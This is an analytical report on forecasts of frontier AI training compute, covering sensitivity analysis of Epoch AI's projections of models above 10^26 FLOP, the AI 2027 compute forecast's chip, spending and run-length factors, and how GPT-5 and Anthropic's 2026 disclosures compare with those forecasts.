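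The total number of models matters in every year, and it matters more over time. In the projection, each additional model has the same chance of exceeding the threshold, so doubling the total doubles the number above it. Investment has less influence because it can only raise the *share* of models above the threshold, which can't exceed 100%. By 2030, the average notable model is projected to use about 10^26 FLOP of training compute. If half of that year's models already exceed 10^26 FLOP, even unlimited spending could only double the number that do. Investment in 2030 differs 33-fold between the conservative and aggressive scenarios, but the final count of models above the threshold differs less than ninefold.

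The evidence on the total number of models is thin. For 2010 to 2024, a straight line that adds three or four models a year fits the data better than exponential growth does. Epoch AI compared the two using the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Lower scores are better, and the line scored 59 and the exponential 71. Epoch AI calls the difference slight, although by the usual convention a gap of more than ten is strong evidence. When the data started in 2000 instead, the exponential fit better, scoring 112 against the line's 124. The line gives 68 new models in 2030 and the exponential gives 162, so the choice of starting year can more than halve the most important input.

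The spread of compute across models also influences the predicted counts throughout. Its shape has varied from year to year, and using the 2017 shape instead of the 2010 one can change the counts by up to a factor of two. That difference is nearly as large as the gap between the median and aggressive totals, but the scenarios don't vary this input because the researchers found it hard to interpret as a single value.

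Hardware efficiency and run length matter least. Like investment, they affect only the size of the largest run, but the researchers put their uncertainty at a factor of 3 to 10, compared with about 300 for investment in 2030. The 300 doesn't match the scenarios, since $1 trillion is only 33 times $30 billion, and even the discarded $2 trillion is only 67 times as much. The 300 could be a mistake for 30, or the researchers may have meant the uncertainty in compute. A factor of 33 for investment and a factor of 3 for each of the other two multiply to about 300.

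This ranking of the inputs applies only to the 10^26 FLOP threshold. At 10^28 FLOP, the size of the largest training run determines whether any models cross the threshold, so investment should matter far more.

### What changing one input at a time misses

The 10^28 threshold also shows how varying one input at a time can mislead. In the conservative scenario, no model reaches that threshold before 2029, so quadrupling the total number of models in 2028 would leave the number above the threshold at zero, and the total would appear not to matter. With the aggressive scenario's investment, quadrupling the total would quadruple the number above the threshold. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one input depends on the value of another.

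The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. Suppose we rescale every input to run from −1 to 1, so that the possible combinations fill a cube with the central forecast in the middle. Changing one input at a time tests only points on the axes, which all lie inside the largest ball that fits in the cube. That ball fills 79% of the space with two inputs (a circle in a square) but only 8% with six. In *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis*, Saltelli and Annoni (2010) proved geometrically that the method is inefficient, and Saltelli (2016) notes that with ten inputs it leaves 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. The method is still common. In *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues found that 42% of the highly cited papers they reviewed failed to explore the range of inputs properly.

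The scenarios partly make up for this by changing three inputs together, but they cover only the cases where the inputs are all low, all medium or all high. None combines a trillion-dollar cluster with just three models near the frontier, which might happen if one developer pulled far ahead.

Variance-based sensitivity analysis, often called the Sobol method after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, lets every input vary at once and divides up the variance of the output. Iooss and Prieur (2017), in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, define the first-order index of an input X for an output Y as

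S = Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average output once we know X, so S is the fraction of the variance that we could expect to remove by learning X. The total index measures the fraction we could expect to remain if we knew every input except X. When the inputs are independent, any gap between the two indices comes from interactions. Estimating both indices for six inputs takes eight batches of simulations. With a thousand runs per batch, that is 8,000 runs, which take little compute for a projection this simple.

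For the compute of the largest run, we don't even need a simulation. Taking logarithms turns the product of investment, price-performance and duration into a sum, and the variances of independent terms add up. Suppose that investment is uncertain by a factor of 33 and the other two by a factor of 3 each, with bell curves of uncertainty on a logarithmic scale. The variances are then proportional to the squares of ln 33 = 3.50 and ln 3 = 1.10:

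investment's share = 3.50² / (3.50² + 1.10² + 1.10²) ≈ 84%

Price-performance and duration account for about 8% each. If the investment factor were 300, its share would be 93%. If it is 33 and the other two factors are both 10, the top of Epoch AI's range, investment's share falls to 54%. Price-performance and duration may therefore matter quite a lot for forecasting the largest run, even though they barely affect the count above 10^26.

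If the three ranges are 80% intervals, the same calculation gives an 80% interval for compute that spans a factor of about 46. That is far less than 300, because three independent inputs are rarely all at their extremes together. Learning the true level of investment would reduce the factor to about 5, while learning price-performance would reduce it only to 39.

### When the inputs move together

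The inputs probably aren't independent. Epoch AI points out that high investment might lead to faster progress in hardware, and that faster progress might shorten training runs by making older chips less attractive. Its projection includes neither effect. Suppose investment and price-performance have a correlation of 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that they move in perfect step. The shares of variance in log compute become:

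| Input | Share if independent | First-order index | Total index | Shapley effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 84% | 89% | 50% | 69% |
| Price-performance | 8% | 44% | 5% | 24% |
| Duration | 8% | 7% | 7% | 7% |

The 80% interval for compute also widens, from a factor of 46 to a factor of 74, because cheap computing power now tends to coincide with large budgets. With a correlation of −0.5, the two would partly offset each other, and the factor would be 27.

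The first-order index of price-performance rises from 8% to 44%, because learning its value now also reduces our uncertainty about investment. The three first-order indices add up to about 140%, since they count some of the variance twice, while the total indices add up to only about 60%. *Shapley effect estimation in reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* (2022) explains that when inputs are correlated, there is no longer a unique way to divide the variance among them, and Sobol indices don't clearly identify where the uncertainty comes from.

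Iooss and Prieur study an alternative called Shapley effects, which come from a rule in game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. We imagine learning the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and average how much variance learning each one removes. The shares are never negative and add up to 100%. We calculated the last column of the table with their exact formula for a case like this one.

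Which index to use depends on the decision. An agency choosing what to measure should look at the first-order index, because a good estimate of price-performance would remove 44% of the variance. But if a government made chips cheaper and nothing else changed, the effect on compute would be much smaller than the 44% suggests, since the correlation alone doesn't mean that cheaper chips bring in more investment.

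An input can even have a Shapley effect without appearing in the model. Iooss and Prieur give an example in which the output depends on a single input, yet another variable with a correlation of 0.5 to that input has a Shapley effect of 12.5%. Epoch AI leaves algorithmic progress out of its projection because there is little evidence on how it affects investment. If algorithmic progress and investment are correlated, better information about algorithms would still narrow the forecast.

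### Scenarios or probabilities?

We can check Kumar and Manning's 90% intervals against outcomes, but we can't score the three scenarios this way because they have no probabilities attached. The shaded 80% bands on the charts are easy to misread, since each shows only the uncertainty that remains if that scenario's investment and model numbers are correct.

Scenarios do make it clearer what would have to happen. An official can compare the size of new clusters with the $30 billion, $200 billion and $1 trillion paths, and see early that one of them is not being met. A single interval makes it much harder to tell which assumption was wrong.

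Scenarios without probabilities are hard to use in decisions. Suppose an agency could examine 300 models by 2030 and wants to know the chance that this won't be enough. If its officials treat the three scenarios as equally likely, the chance is one in three. If they give the aggressive scenario a 10% chance, it is one in ten. The projection gives no reason to prefer either answer. The same problem arose after the UN's climate panel published 40 emissions scenarios without probabilities in 2000. Researchers who needed a probability range for future warming treated 35 of them as equally likely.

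The chance of all three inputs being low also depends on how correlated they are. If each had a 10% chance of being as low as its conservative value, the chance of all three being that low would be 10% if they always moved together but only 0.1% if they were independent. The chance of 61 models or fewer would be higher than 0.1%, because other combinations could also produce a low count. Epoch AI concedes that low investment combined with few models near the frontier isn't necessarily likely.

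The researchers did have some data for a distribution. In March 2025, 13 staff members gave median, 10th-percentile and 90th-percentile forecasts for investment in 2028 and for the number of near-frontier models in 2027. The chosen paths roughly match the average answers, but this is weak support for the scenarios because the staff had presumably seen much of the same evidence as the colleagues who designed them.

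The backtest doesn't supply the missing probabilities either, because it covers a single target year and can't show how often the outcome would be as far from the central path as the conservative or aggressive scenario is. The five-year version looks about as far ahead as the 2030 projection. Its average error of 8.5 models would be small compared with the median scenario's 162 new models in 2030, but large compared with the 11 near the frontier.

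### What counts as one model

The projection counts all versions built on the same training run as one model, but the European Commission's guidelines count a modified model as new if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A developer might train a model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP and then release four modified versions, three using an extra 5% of the original compute each and the fourth using an extra 40%. This family would count as one model under the projection's rule, two under the one-third rule, and five under a law that counted every release. If all 235 models in the median scenario had families like this, the total would be 235, 470 or 1,175. The definition of a model could therefore change the count more than switching from the median to the aggressive scenario.

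Even a single organisation can find the rule hard to apply. Epoch AI's list of 33 models above 10^25 FLOP has separate entries for GPT-4o and for OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3. OpenAI probably built o1 and o3 on a model at least as capable as GPT-4o. If that model was GPT-4o itself, the projection's rule would merge the entries.

Under any of these definitions, the projection leaves out notable models whose compute nobody has been able to estimate. Including them would raise the yearly total in 2030 by about a tenth. The projection also leaves out models that a developer uses internally and never announces. A law would cover those models if its duties began with training instead of release.

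## The AI 2027 compute forecast: chips, spending and the limits on growth

Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, derived the growth rate of 3.4x a year that Kumar and Manning weighted most heavily. It starts with how many AI chips the world's factories can make, then estimates how many the leading company will get, whereas Epoch AI's projection started with what companies would spend on a cluster. Each step has its own limit, and a forecaster can check each one against separate data.

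### From chip factories to the leading company

Dean counts compute in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean expects computing speed per unit of chip area to grow 1.35x a year, in line with the past trend, and the total chip area produced to grow 1.65x a year. Together, these would make the new compute produced each year about 2.25x the previous year's.

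The 1.65x comes from bottlenecks in manufacturing. An AI chip needs a processor cut from a silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two so that data moves quickly between them. Wafers were plentiful, since AI chips used at most 3% of the most advanced production lines at the manufacturer TSMC in 2023, but packaging and memory were scarcer. Dean expected capacity for both to double each year, then divided that growth factor by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make.

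The third factor is the leading company's share of the world's compute. Dean uses OpenAI as the example and projects that its share will rise from 5% at the end of 2024 to between 15% and 20% three years later, or roughly 1.5x a year. The company's compute then grows by 2.25 × 1.5 ≈ 3.4x a year, so it is about 40 times larger by December 2027.

To estimate the size of training runs, Dean assumes that the company uses 40% of its compute for training until 2027, when the share starts to fall. That gives runs of 10^27 FLOP by May 2025, 4 × 10^27 by February 2026 and 2 × 10^28 by March 2027.

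### What happened to each factor

Dean's forecast total of 18 million H100-equivalents for the end of 2025 was nearly right, but partly by luck. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million by then, of which perhaps 16 million were running. But the stock had tripled during the year, so it must have started at less than 7 million. Dean started from 8.5 million and assumed growth of only 2.1x, two errors that mostly cancelled and so would not show up in a test of the total alone.

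World compute is still growing faster than 2.25x a year. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the increase at 2.6x over a year, which would take 20 million H100-equivalents to about 52 million. Dean expected 40 million at the end of 2026. Sales growth shows signs of slowing further, but Epoch AI finds them statistically insignificant and notes that they may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin.

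Dean also identified the right bottlenecks. TSMC's packaging capacity rose from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 to 65,000–75,000 a year later, according to benchmarks that Epoch AI collected. That is about 1.9x, close to the doubling Dean assumed before adjusting for difficulty. As packaging became easier to get, memory became the main constraint. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that all three major memory suppliers have effectively sold out and that the shortage should last through 2027. Wafers may be the next constraint. Dean expected wafer supply to slow growth in chip production to around 1.25x a year after 2027, which would reduce growth in new compute to 1.25 × 1.35 ≈ 1.7x.

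The leading company's share has grown about as forecast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's compute grew 4.5x, from 386,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million at the end of 2025. World compute tripled, so OpenAI's share grew by 1.5x, to between 10% and 15% of the compute then running. Uncertainty in the estimate weakens this confirmation. The 90% interval for OpenAI's compute in 2025 runs from 1.25 million to 2.19 million, so the share could have grown by anything from 1.1x to 1.9x.

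That share can't keep growing for long if rival developers' shares grow too. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the five leading US developers together used 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide. If all five kept growing a third faster than the world total, they would need the entire total by spring 2029.

Dean underestimated how much electricity a given amount of compute would need. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025, or about 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, which is almost 50% more than the 0.75 kilowatts Dean had assumed.

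A large training run also needs many chips in one place, or in a few places with very fast connections. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3x a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found a slower doubling time of nine months for leading systems over a longer period. The record rose from 100,000 H100-equivalents in September 2024 to 760,000 in May 2026. At that point, Epoch AI expected SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 to reach 1.1 million in July, with no larger site until October 2027. Known plans go up to 3.7 million by January 2028, which implies growth of only 2.2x a year from July 2026.

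Compute became available roughly on schedule or early, but training runs were smaller than forecast. Grok 4, still the largest known run, was half the size of the one Dean expected by May 2025. A lack of chips doesn't explain the gap, because the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 could perform 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days at 40% utilisation. Developers give any one run a much smaller share of their compute than Dean assumed, so a forecast based on chip supply is more useful as an upper limit on the largest run than as a prediction of its size.

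### Run length has to stop growing

Dean's 3.4x is compatible with the 5x trend in the largest training run, because runs have also been getting longer. Epoch AI estimates that training time for leading language models has grown by about 1.4x a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from 1.3x to 1.5x. Multiplying the two growth rates gives about 4.8x a year.

However, a very long run is a bad investment. Chips and algorithms keep improving, and a developer who starts early has to begin with the older ones. Suppose that the release date is fixed, that the developer can't upgrade anything during the run, and that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous yearly rate r. A run of L years then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

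L × e^(−rL)

The first term is the time available, and the second is the penalty for starting L years before release. The product is largest when L = 1/r. Epoch AI's central estimates are that hardware price-performance improves by 1.35x a year and algorithms by 3x. This makes r equal to ln(1.35 × 3) ≈ 1.4, so the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. If the current trend continues, leading runs will reach that length in May 2027, with a 90% interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

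Much of that uncertainty is about how fast algorithms will improve. The best length is twelve months if they improve by only 2x a year, and less than six months if they improve by 6x.

The limit is also soft: a run 50% longer than the best length achieves only 9% less useful training. Extending a run from 4.3 months to 8.6 doubles the FLOP but achieves only 21% more useful training, so developers may stop lengthening their runs well before they reach the limit.

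When run length stops growing, the 5x trend falls to 5/1.4, or about 3.6x. The table shows how much this delays the first crossing of two thresholds, starting from Grok 4 in July 2025.

| When run length stops growing | First run above 10^28 FLOP | First run above 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| After the crossing | May 2027 | October 2028 |
| May 2027 (central estimate) | May 2027 | March 2029 |
| August 2025 (early end of the interval) | November 2027 | August 2029 |

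Under the central estimate, the date for crossing 10^28 doesn't change, because the 5x trend reaches 10^28 in the same month that run length reaches its limit. The 10^29 crossing is delayed by about five months. If run length had already stopped growing in August 2025, the delays would be about six months for 10^28 and ten months for 10^29.

Developers could compensate by using more chips, either by building clusters faster or by spreading a run over several sites. They would probably need to, because Colossus 2 alone, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents at 40% utilisation, would take about 8.6 months to reach the 10^28 FLOP threshold, which is about as long as the economic limit on a run.

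### Spending can fall

Spending can fall, not just level off as run length can, but so far it has grown faster than almost anyone expected. The research firm TrendForce forecasts that nine large cloud companies will make $957 billion of capital investments in 2026, 106% more than in 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers’ 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026). Dean had expected $600 billion of spending on AI data centres that year. The totals aren't directly comparable, since cloud companies also invest in other things. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of the money also goes to leases and power contracts for later years.

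Forecasts of hyperscaler spending growth over the next two years differ widely. TrendForce expects 60% growth in 2027, up from its earlier forecast of 50%, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. UBS expects 25% in 2027 and 6% in 2028, as Read reported in *Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*. Estimates collected by FactSet (2026) show spending by the five largest US companies rising from about $690 billion in fiscal 2026 to $900 billion in 2028, or 14% a year.

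If chips become 30% more cost-effective each year, 60% more spending buys 2.1 times as much new compute as the year before, and 14% more buys 1.5 times as much. The same calculation gives 2.2x for 2025, but new compute grew 2.7x that year, perhaps because more of each budget went to chips. The calculation may therefore underestimate growth. Even so, only the TrendForce forecast comes close to the recent trend of 2.5x.

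Big technology companies increasingly need outside money to fund their investment. According to Epoch AI, capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle has been growing by 70% a year and their operating cash flow by 23%. Epoch AI projected that their total spending would overtake their total cash flow around the third quarter of 2026. After that, the companies would have to borrow, sell shares or use up their savings to keep increasing investment. Oracle's capital spending had already overtaken its cash flow by June 2026, and Amazon's was just doing so. On these trends, Alphabet's would follow in early 2027 and Meta's later that year. AI developers are exposed too, because they rent most of their compute and Epoch AI estimates that these five companies own 71% of the world's supply.

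Lenders were still willing to fund new construction in the summer, and Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that finance was unlikely to be the immediate limit. It found nearly $50 billion of debt behind data centres and chips for Anthropic, which had less than $9 billion in annualised revenue when it announced the plan. However, suppliers had guaranteed much of the debt, so the arrangement depends on lenders trusting them as well as Anthropic. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, backs $30 billion of a $34.5 billion loan. Lenders charged 5.75% on the largest part that Broadcom backs and 8.5% on the part it doesn't, although lenders of the unbacked part would also wait longer for repayment if the loan ran into trouble.

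By December, Bloomberg Intelligence had cut its forecast of spending by smaller AI cloud companies in 2027–2030 from $1.27 trillion to $755 billion, citing problems with financing, permits and construction, according to CFi.CN's *AI新云数据中心资本开支将砍40% 增长前景大幅下修* (2026). Bloomberg's analysts think most of the conditions that favoured these companies' rapid expansion have weakened, and that their spending growth could slow from about 40% in 2027 to under 10% in 2028. They cut their forecast for Microsoft by 11% and for Amazon by only 2%.

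The cuts are therefore concentrated among the companies with the weakest finances. That makes a sudden halt less likely, but the larger companies' plans matter most for the largest training runs. OpenAI expects its capacity to reach the "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the companies that rent data centers to OpenAI have to add about 10 in two years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a typical up-front cost of $38 billion per gigawatt, so the added capacity would cost around $380 billion.

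### Why a funding shock acts late

Chips that are already installed can keep running when share prices fall. OpenAI rents chips mostly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so they stay in its fleet for years. Lenders have also committed money that companies haven't spent yet. They are lending $34.5 billion for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, with around $24 billion due to be paid out by summer 2027, and Anthropic has agreed to lease the chips for five years.

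The largest data centres go from empty land to operation in a little under two years, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. If a company cancelled such a project in November 2026, before breaking ground, its capacity would be missing from late 2028, and a nine-month training run on it would have finished in mid-2029. Cancelled chip orders have an effect sooner. Manufacturers make the processor about 16 weeks before a chip ships, installation can take another three months, and then the training run has to finish. An order cancelled in November 2026 might affect models completed from early 2028.

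Compute also accumulates, so the total can keep growing after spending stops growing. The 2025 figures imply sales of about 13 million H100-equivalents that year. If sales grow 2.5x in 2026, the world total reaches 53 million at the end of the year. If spending is then flat in 2027 and chips become 30% more cost-effective, companies buy another 43 million, and the total grows 1.8x. Even if spending halves in 2027, the total grows 1.4x.

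The lag applies to the supply of compute, but a developer can change how it uses its chips within days. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving customers, after giving R&D a larger share in 2024. In a model described in Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the world's capacity to serve AI users grows by 3–4x a year, while their demand grows by about 10x. A developer short of cash could rent out chips or serve more paying customers instead of starting a large training run, and an agency that watches only construction sites would miss the change.

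### Giving each factor a ceiling and a date

These checks suggest a safer way to forecast than extending the 5x trend: split the trend into factors, estimate each factor's limit and when growth might reach it, and then recalculate. Recent growth in the largest run is roughly the product of 2.5x for world compute, 1.4x for the leading company's share of it and 1.4x for run length, assuming the company devotes a constant fraction of its compute to its largest run.

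Each row in the table below adds another factor that stops growing. Earlier commitments should keep spending growing through 2027, so it is flat only from 2028, while chips still become 30% more cost-effective every year.

| What stops growing | From | Growth of the largest run afterwards | First run above 10^29 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 5x | October 2028 |
| Run length | May 2027 | 3.6x | March 2029 |
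| Run length and spending | January 2028 | 2.5x, falling to 2.2x | October 2029 |
| Run length, spending and the leader's share | January 2028 | 1.8x, falling to 1.4x | Spring 2031 |

A forecaster who used only Epoch AI's 4x to 6x interval for the growth rate would expect the crossing between June 2028 and May 2029. The dates in the last two rows are both later. If there is more than a 5% chance that spending will be flat from 2028 and run length will have stopped growing, a 90% interval can't end before October 2029. UBS already expects spending to grow only 6% in 2028, so it's hard to put the chance of flat spending that low.

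The early end of the interval needs less adjustment. It is physically possible for a developer to cross sooner by giving one run a much larger part of its compute. But run length, market share and cash flow are all approaching limits, and none of these limits would speed up growth. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*, the AI 2027 team's own review, also forecasts slower growth in training compute.

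Forecasters should widen their ranges more for later years. We can infer a good deal about 2027 from memory shortages and the commitments already made, but growth by 2030 depends mainly on how much of the economy AI can absorb. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers can no longer increase their share, growing their compute by 4x a year would require AI investment to more than double annually. Even doubling each year from $1 trillion in 2027 would bring investment to $8 trillion in 2030, or about 8% of today's world economy. A forecast that extends the 5x trend to 2030 assumes, at least implicitly, investment growth of this kind.

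These factors are correlated, like the inputs to Epoch AI's projection. A funding shock would probably reduce the leading company's share as well as world supply, because investors pay for much of its compute, and that makes the last row more likely. But if chips stopped improving while algorithms continued to improve by 3x a year, the best run length would rise from 8.6 months to 10.9, which would make up for some of the lost hardware.

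## GPT-5 and the Claude models of 2026: forecasts compared with what happened

Chips, electricity and money limit how large a training run can be, but developers don't have to train at the limit. Until 2025, they usually used a larger run to produce a better flagship model. Each whole-number generation of OpenAI's GPT models used about 100 times the compute of the one before, until GPT-5 broke that pattern in August 2025. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 used less compute than xAI had used for Grok-3 in early 2025.

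### How much compute GPT-5 took

Epoch AI concluded in *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI very likely used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. The analysis gives no figure for GPT-5, so a rough range for its compute has to start from GPT-4.5.

For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumes a cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips and a run of 90 to 165 days, based partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. At 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation, the low ends of these ranges give 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and the high ends give 5.7 × 10^26, with a middle value of about 2.7 × 10^26. But in its list of models above 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI inferred only 6.4 × 10^25 from GPT-4.5's test scores. The hardware estimate is probably better. Many people found GPT-4.5 disappointing, and inferring compute from test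 scores gives too low an estimate for a model that scores badly for its size.

Epoch AI also estimates that new post-training methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. Taking a tenth of GPT-4.5's compute as a low guess for GPT-5 and all of it as the ceiling gives a range of about 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP, so GPT-5 could be on either side of the 10^26 threshold.

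According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, continuing the GPT trend would have taken about 10^27 FLOP. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication that such a run would need at least 200,000 chips, and probably more, when OpenAI had around 500,000 in total. OpenAI would likely have had to use about half its chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible" because the company also needed them for customers and experiments.

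Most state-of-the-art models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of under 1.6x a year, and GPT-5 was an extreme case. The compute used in the largest runs grew about 5x a year over the same period, but those runs didn't always produce the best models, so forecasts of the largest run no longer reliably predicted the best model's compute.

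### Why smaller runs produced better models

Until recently, developers typically spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Around September 2024, researchers found effective ways to scale up the post-training of "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. Tripling post-training compute then became at least as useful as tripling pre-training compute, and far cheaper. Epoch AI gives the example of a model that costs $200 million to pre-train and $2 million to post-train. Tripling its post-training would add $4 million to the cost, compared with $400 million for tripling its pre-training.

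OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. But post-training needs a lot of testing, which is slower and more expensive on a large model, and it needs high-quality training problems that take time to collect. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding, and customers had been expecting GPT-5 since 2023. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI chose to post-train a smaller model as far as it could in the time available.

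This approach can't save compute for long, because post-training takes up a larger share of training compute as it grows. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers can scale up this kind of post-training tenfold every four months. Starting from 1% of pre-training compute, it would reach 10% after four months and 100% after eight. Tripling it from there would double total training compute. In September 2025, Epoch AI didn't expect the rapid growth to last much more than a year.

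### Most research compute goes to experiments

Even a developer with a huge research budget spends most of it on work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which disclosed their research spending when they went public.

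| Developer | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Implied spending on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million |

The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. The OpenAI figures are for 2024, and the others are for twelve-month periods ending in 2025. MiniMax's share depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have been anywhere from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%, although that is probably too low because the research spending still includes work on them.

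These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of FLOP than of spending, because experiments leave chips idle more often.

Companies behind the frontier may need fewer experiments, since they can copy what worked for others. MiniMax fits that idea, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai doesn't clearly fit, and three companies are too few to tell. If the idea is right, a follower could train a model above a threshold on a much smaller research budget than the leader needed.

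When final runs use a small share of a company's compute, its total compute is also a weaker guide to the size of its largest run. OpenAI's spending on research compute was projected to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, so developing GPT-5 probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5, even though the final run was smaller. A company in OpenAI's position could also triple the compute used in its final runs without buying more chips, by moving a fifth of its research compute budget from experiments to final runs.

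The 40% of AI compute that Kumar and Manning assign to released models looks high compared with OpenAI's share, which was under 10% in 2024. An error in this share has little effect on the forecast if the real share stays constant and the forecast starts from past training runs. But if the real share falls, as OpenAI's may have done in 2025, the forecast will be too high.

### What Anthropic disclosed

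On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish said that people outside the company had overestimated the compute used to train Claude. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reported that most of that year's models, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP, and in many cases much less. McCandlish later clarified that the total includes post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* on LessWrong (backslashN, 2026).

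McCandlish said only that "most" models were below the threshold, without naming them or giving figures for individual models, so several could be above it. The forum user Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, points out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, could therefore have used more than 10^26 FLOP, and guesses that Opus 5.5 did too. Nesov had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP for the Opus 4 series, but now thinks several of its later versions used less than 10^26.

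The statement also covers only released models. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published the same day, charts how well Anthropic's models predict text after pre-training, including three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. 机器之心 describes the November model as a significant advance on Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic had released. Nobody outside the company knows how much compute any of the three took.

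We should be careful about applying the disclosure to other developers. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, though it can't see their data. If so, models of similar ability from other companies may well be above 10^26. The disclosure also supports Anthropic's argument that laws should apply from a lower threshold, though that would bring more of its own models under regulation.

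### Scoring the 2025 forecasts

By the end of 2025, public estimates put Grok-3 and Grok 4 well above 10^26 FLOP. It is less clear whether GPT-4.5 and Claude Opus 4 crossed that threshold. Estimates for GPT-4.5 are above it when based on hardware evidence but below it when based on test scores. Epoch AI's central estimate for Claude Opus 4 is 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but its stated range runs from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26.

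We can estimate how many models have passed the threshold by giving each one a probability of being above it and adding up the probabilities. The probability is close to 1 for both Grok-3 and Grok 4, and about 0.5 for Opus 4. For GPT-4.5, it is about 0.9 if we trust the hardware estimate and about 0.3 if we trust the test scores. The total is 3.4 or 2.8, so the expected number of known models above 10^26 by the end of 2025 is about three.

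| Forecast | Prediction | Known from public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2025 | 3 to 11 models above 10^26 | about 3 |
| Epoch AI, start of 2026 | about 10 models above 10^26 | about 3 |
| Kumar and Manning, end of 2026 | 12 to 38 models above 10^26 | no reliable count |
| Epoch AI, start of 2027 | about 30 models above 10^26, or 10 to 80 across the scenarios | no reliable count |
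| 5x yearly growth from Grok 4, December 2026 | largest run of 4.9 × 10^27 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |

Kumar and Manning's interval for 2025 just about contains the known count. But that was an easy test, because when they published in April they believed two models had already passed the threshold, so only one more had to follow. Epoch AI's median was about three times the known count.

But the known count is only a minimum, because it may miss models whose compute nobody has been able to estimate. It can therefore show that a forecast was too low, but not that one was too high. Eight of the 33 models on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list have no compute estimate, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the list stops before the second half of the year. Seven undetected models would make Epoch AI's median exactly right.

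McCandlish's statement is unusual because it puts an upper limit on the count, at least for one leading developer. To reach 12 by the end of 2026, all developers together would need about nine new models above 10^26 during the year, which still seems quite possible. Reaching 30 would take about 27. If Anthropic contributed only a few, other companies would need to produce more than twenty, and Epoch AI counts versions built on the same pre-training run only once. I expect a full count to be below 30, but it could easily fall within a range of 12 to 38.

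Epoch AI still lists Grok 4, from July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about a tenth of the compute that the 5x trend implies for December 2026. Seventeen months without a new record doesn't clearly show that the trend has broken, because fourteen months passed between Gemini Ultra and Grok-3, and Grok-3 then came in above the trend. You's prediction that there would be no new 10^27 pre-training run until 2027 is consistent with everything public so far, though a secret run could already have proved it wrong.

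Developers could settle most of this without revealing exact figures. We only need to know whether each model exceeds 10^26 to score a forecast of how many do.

### Will large runs return?

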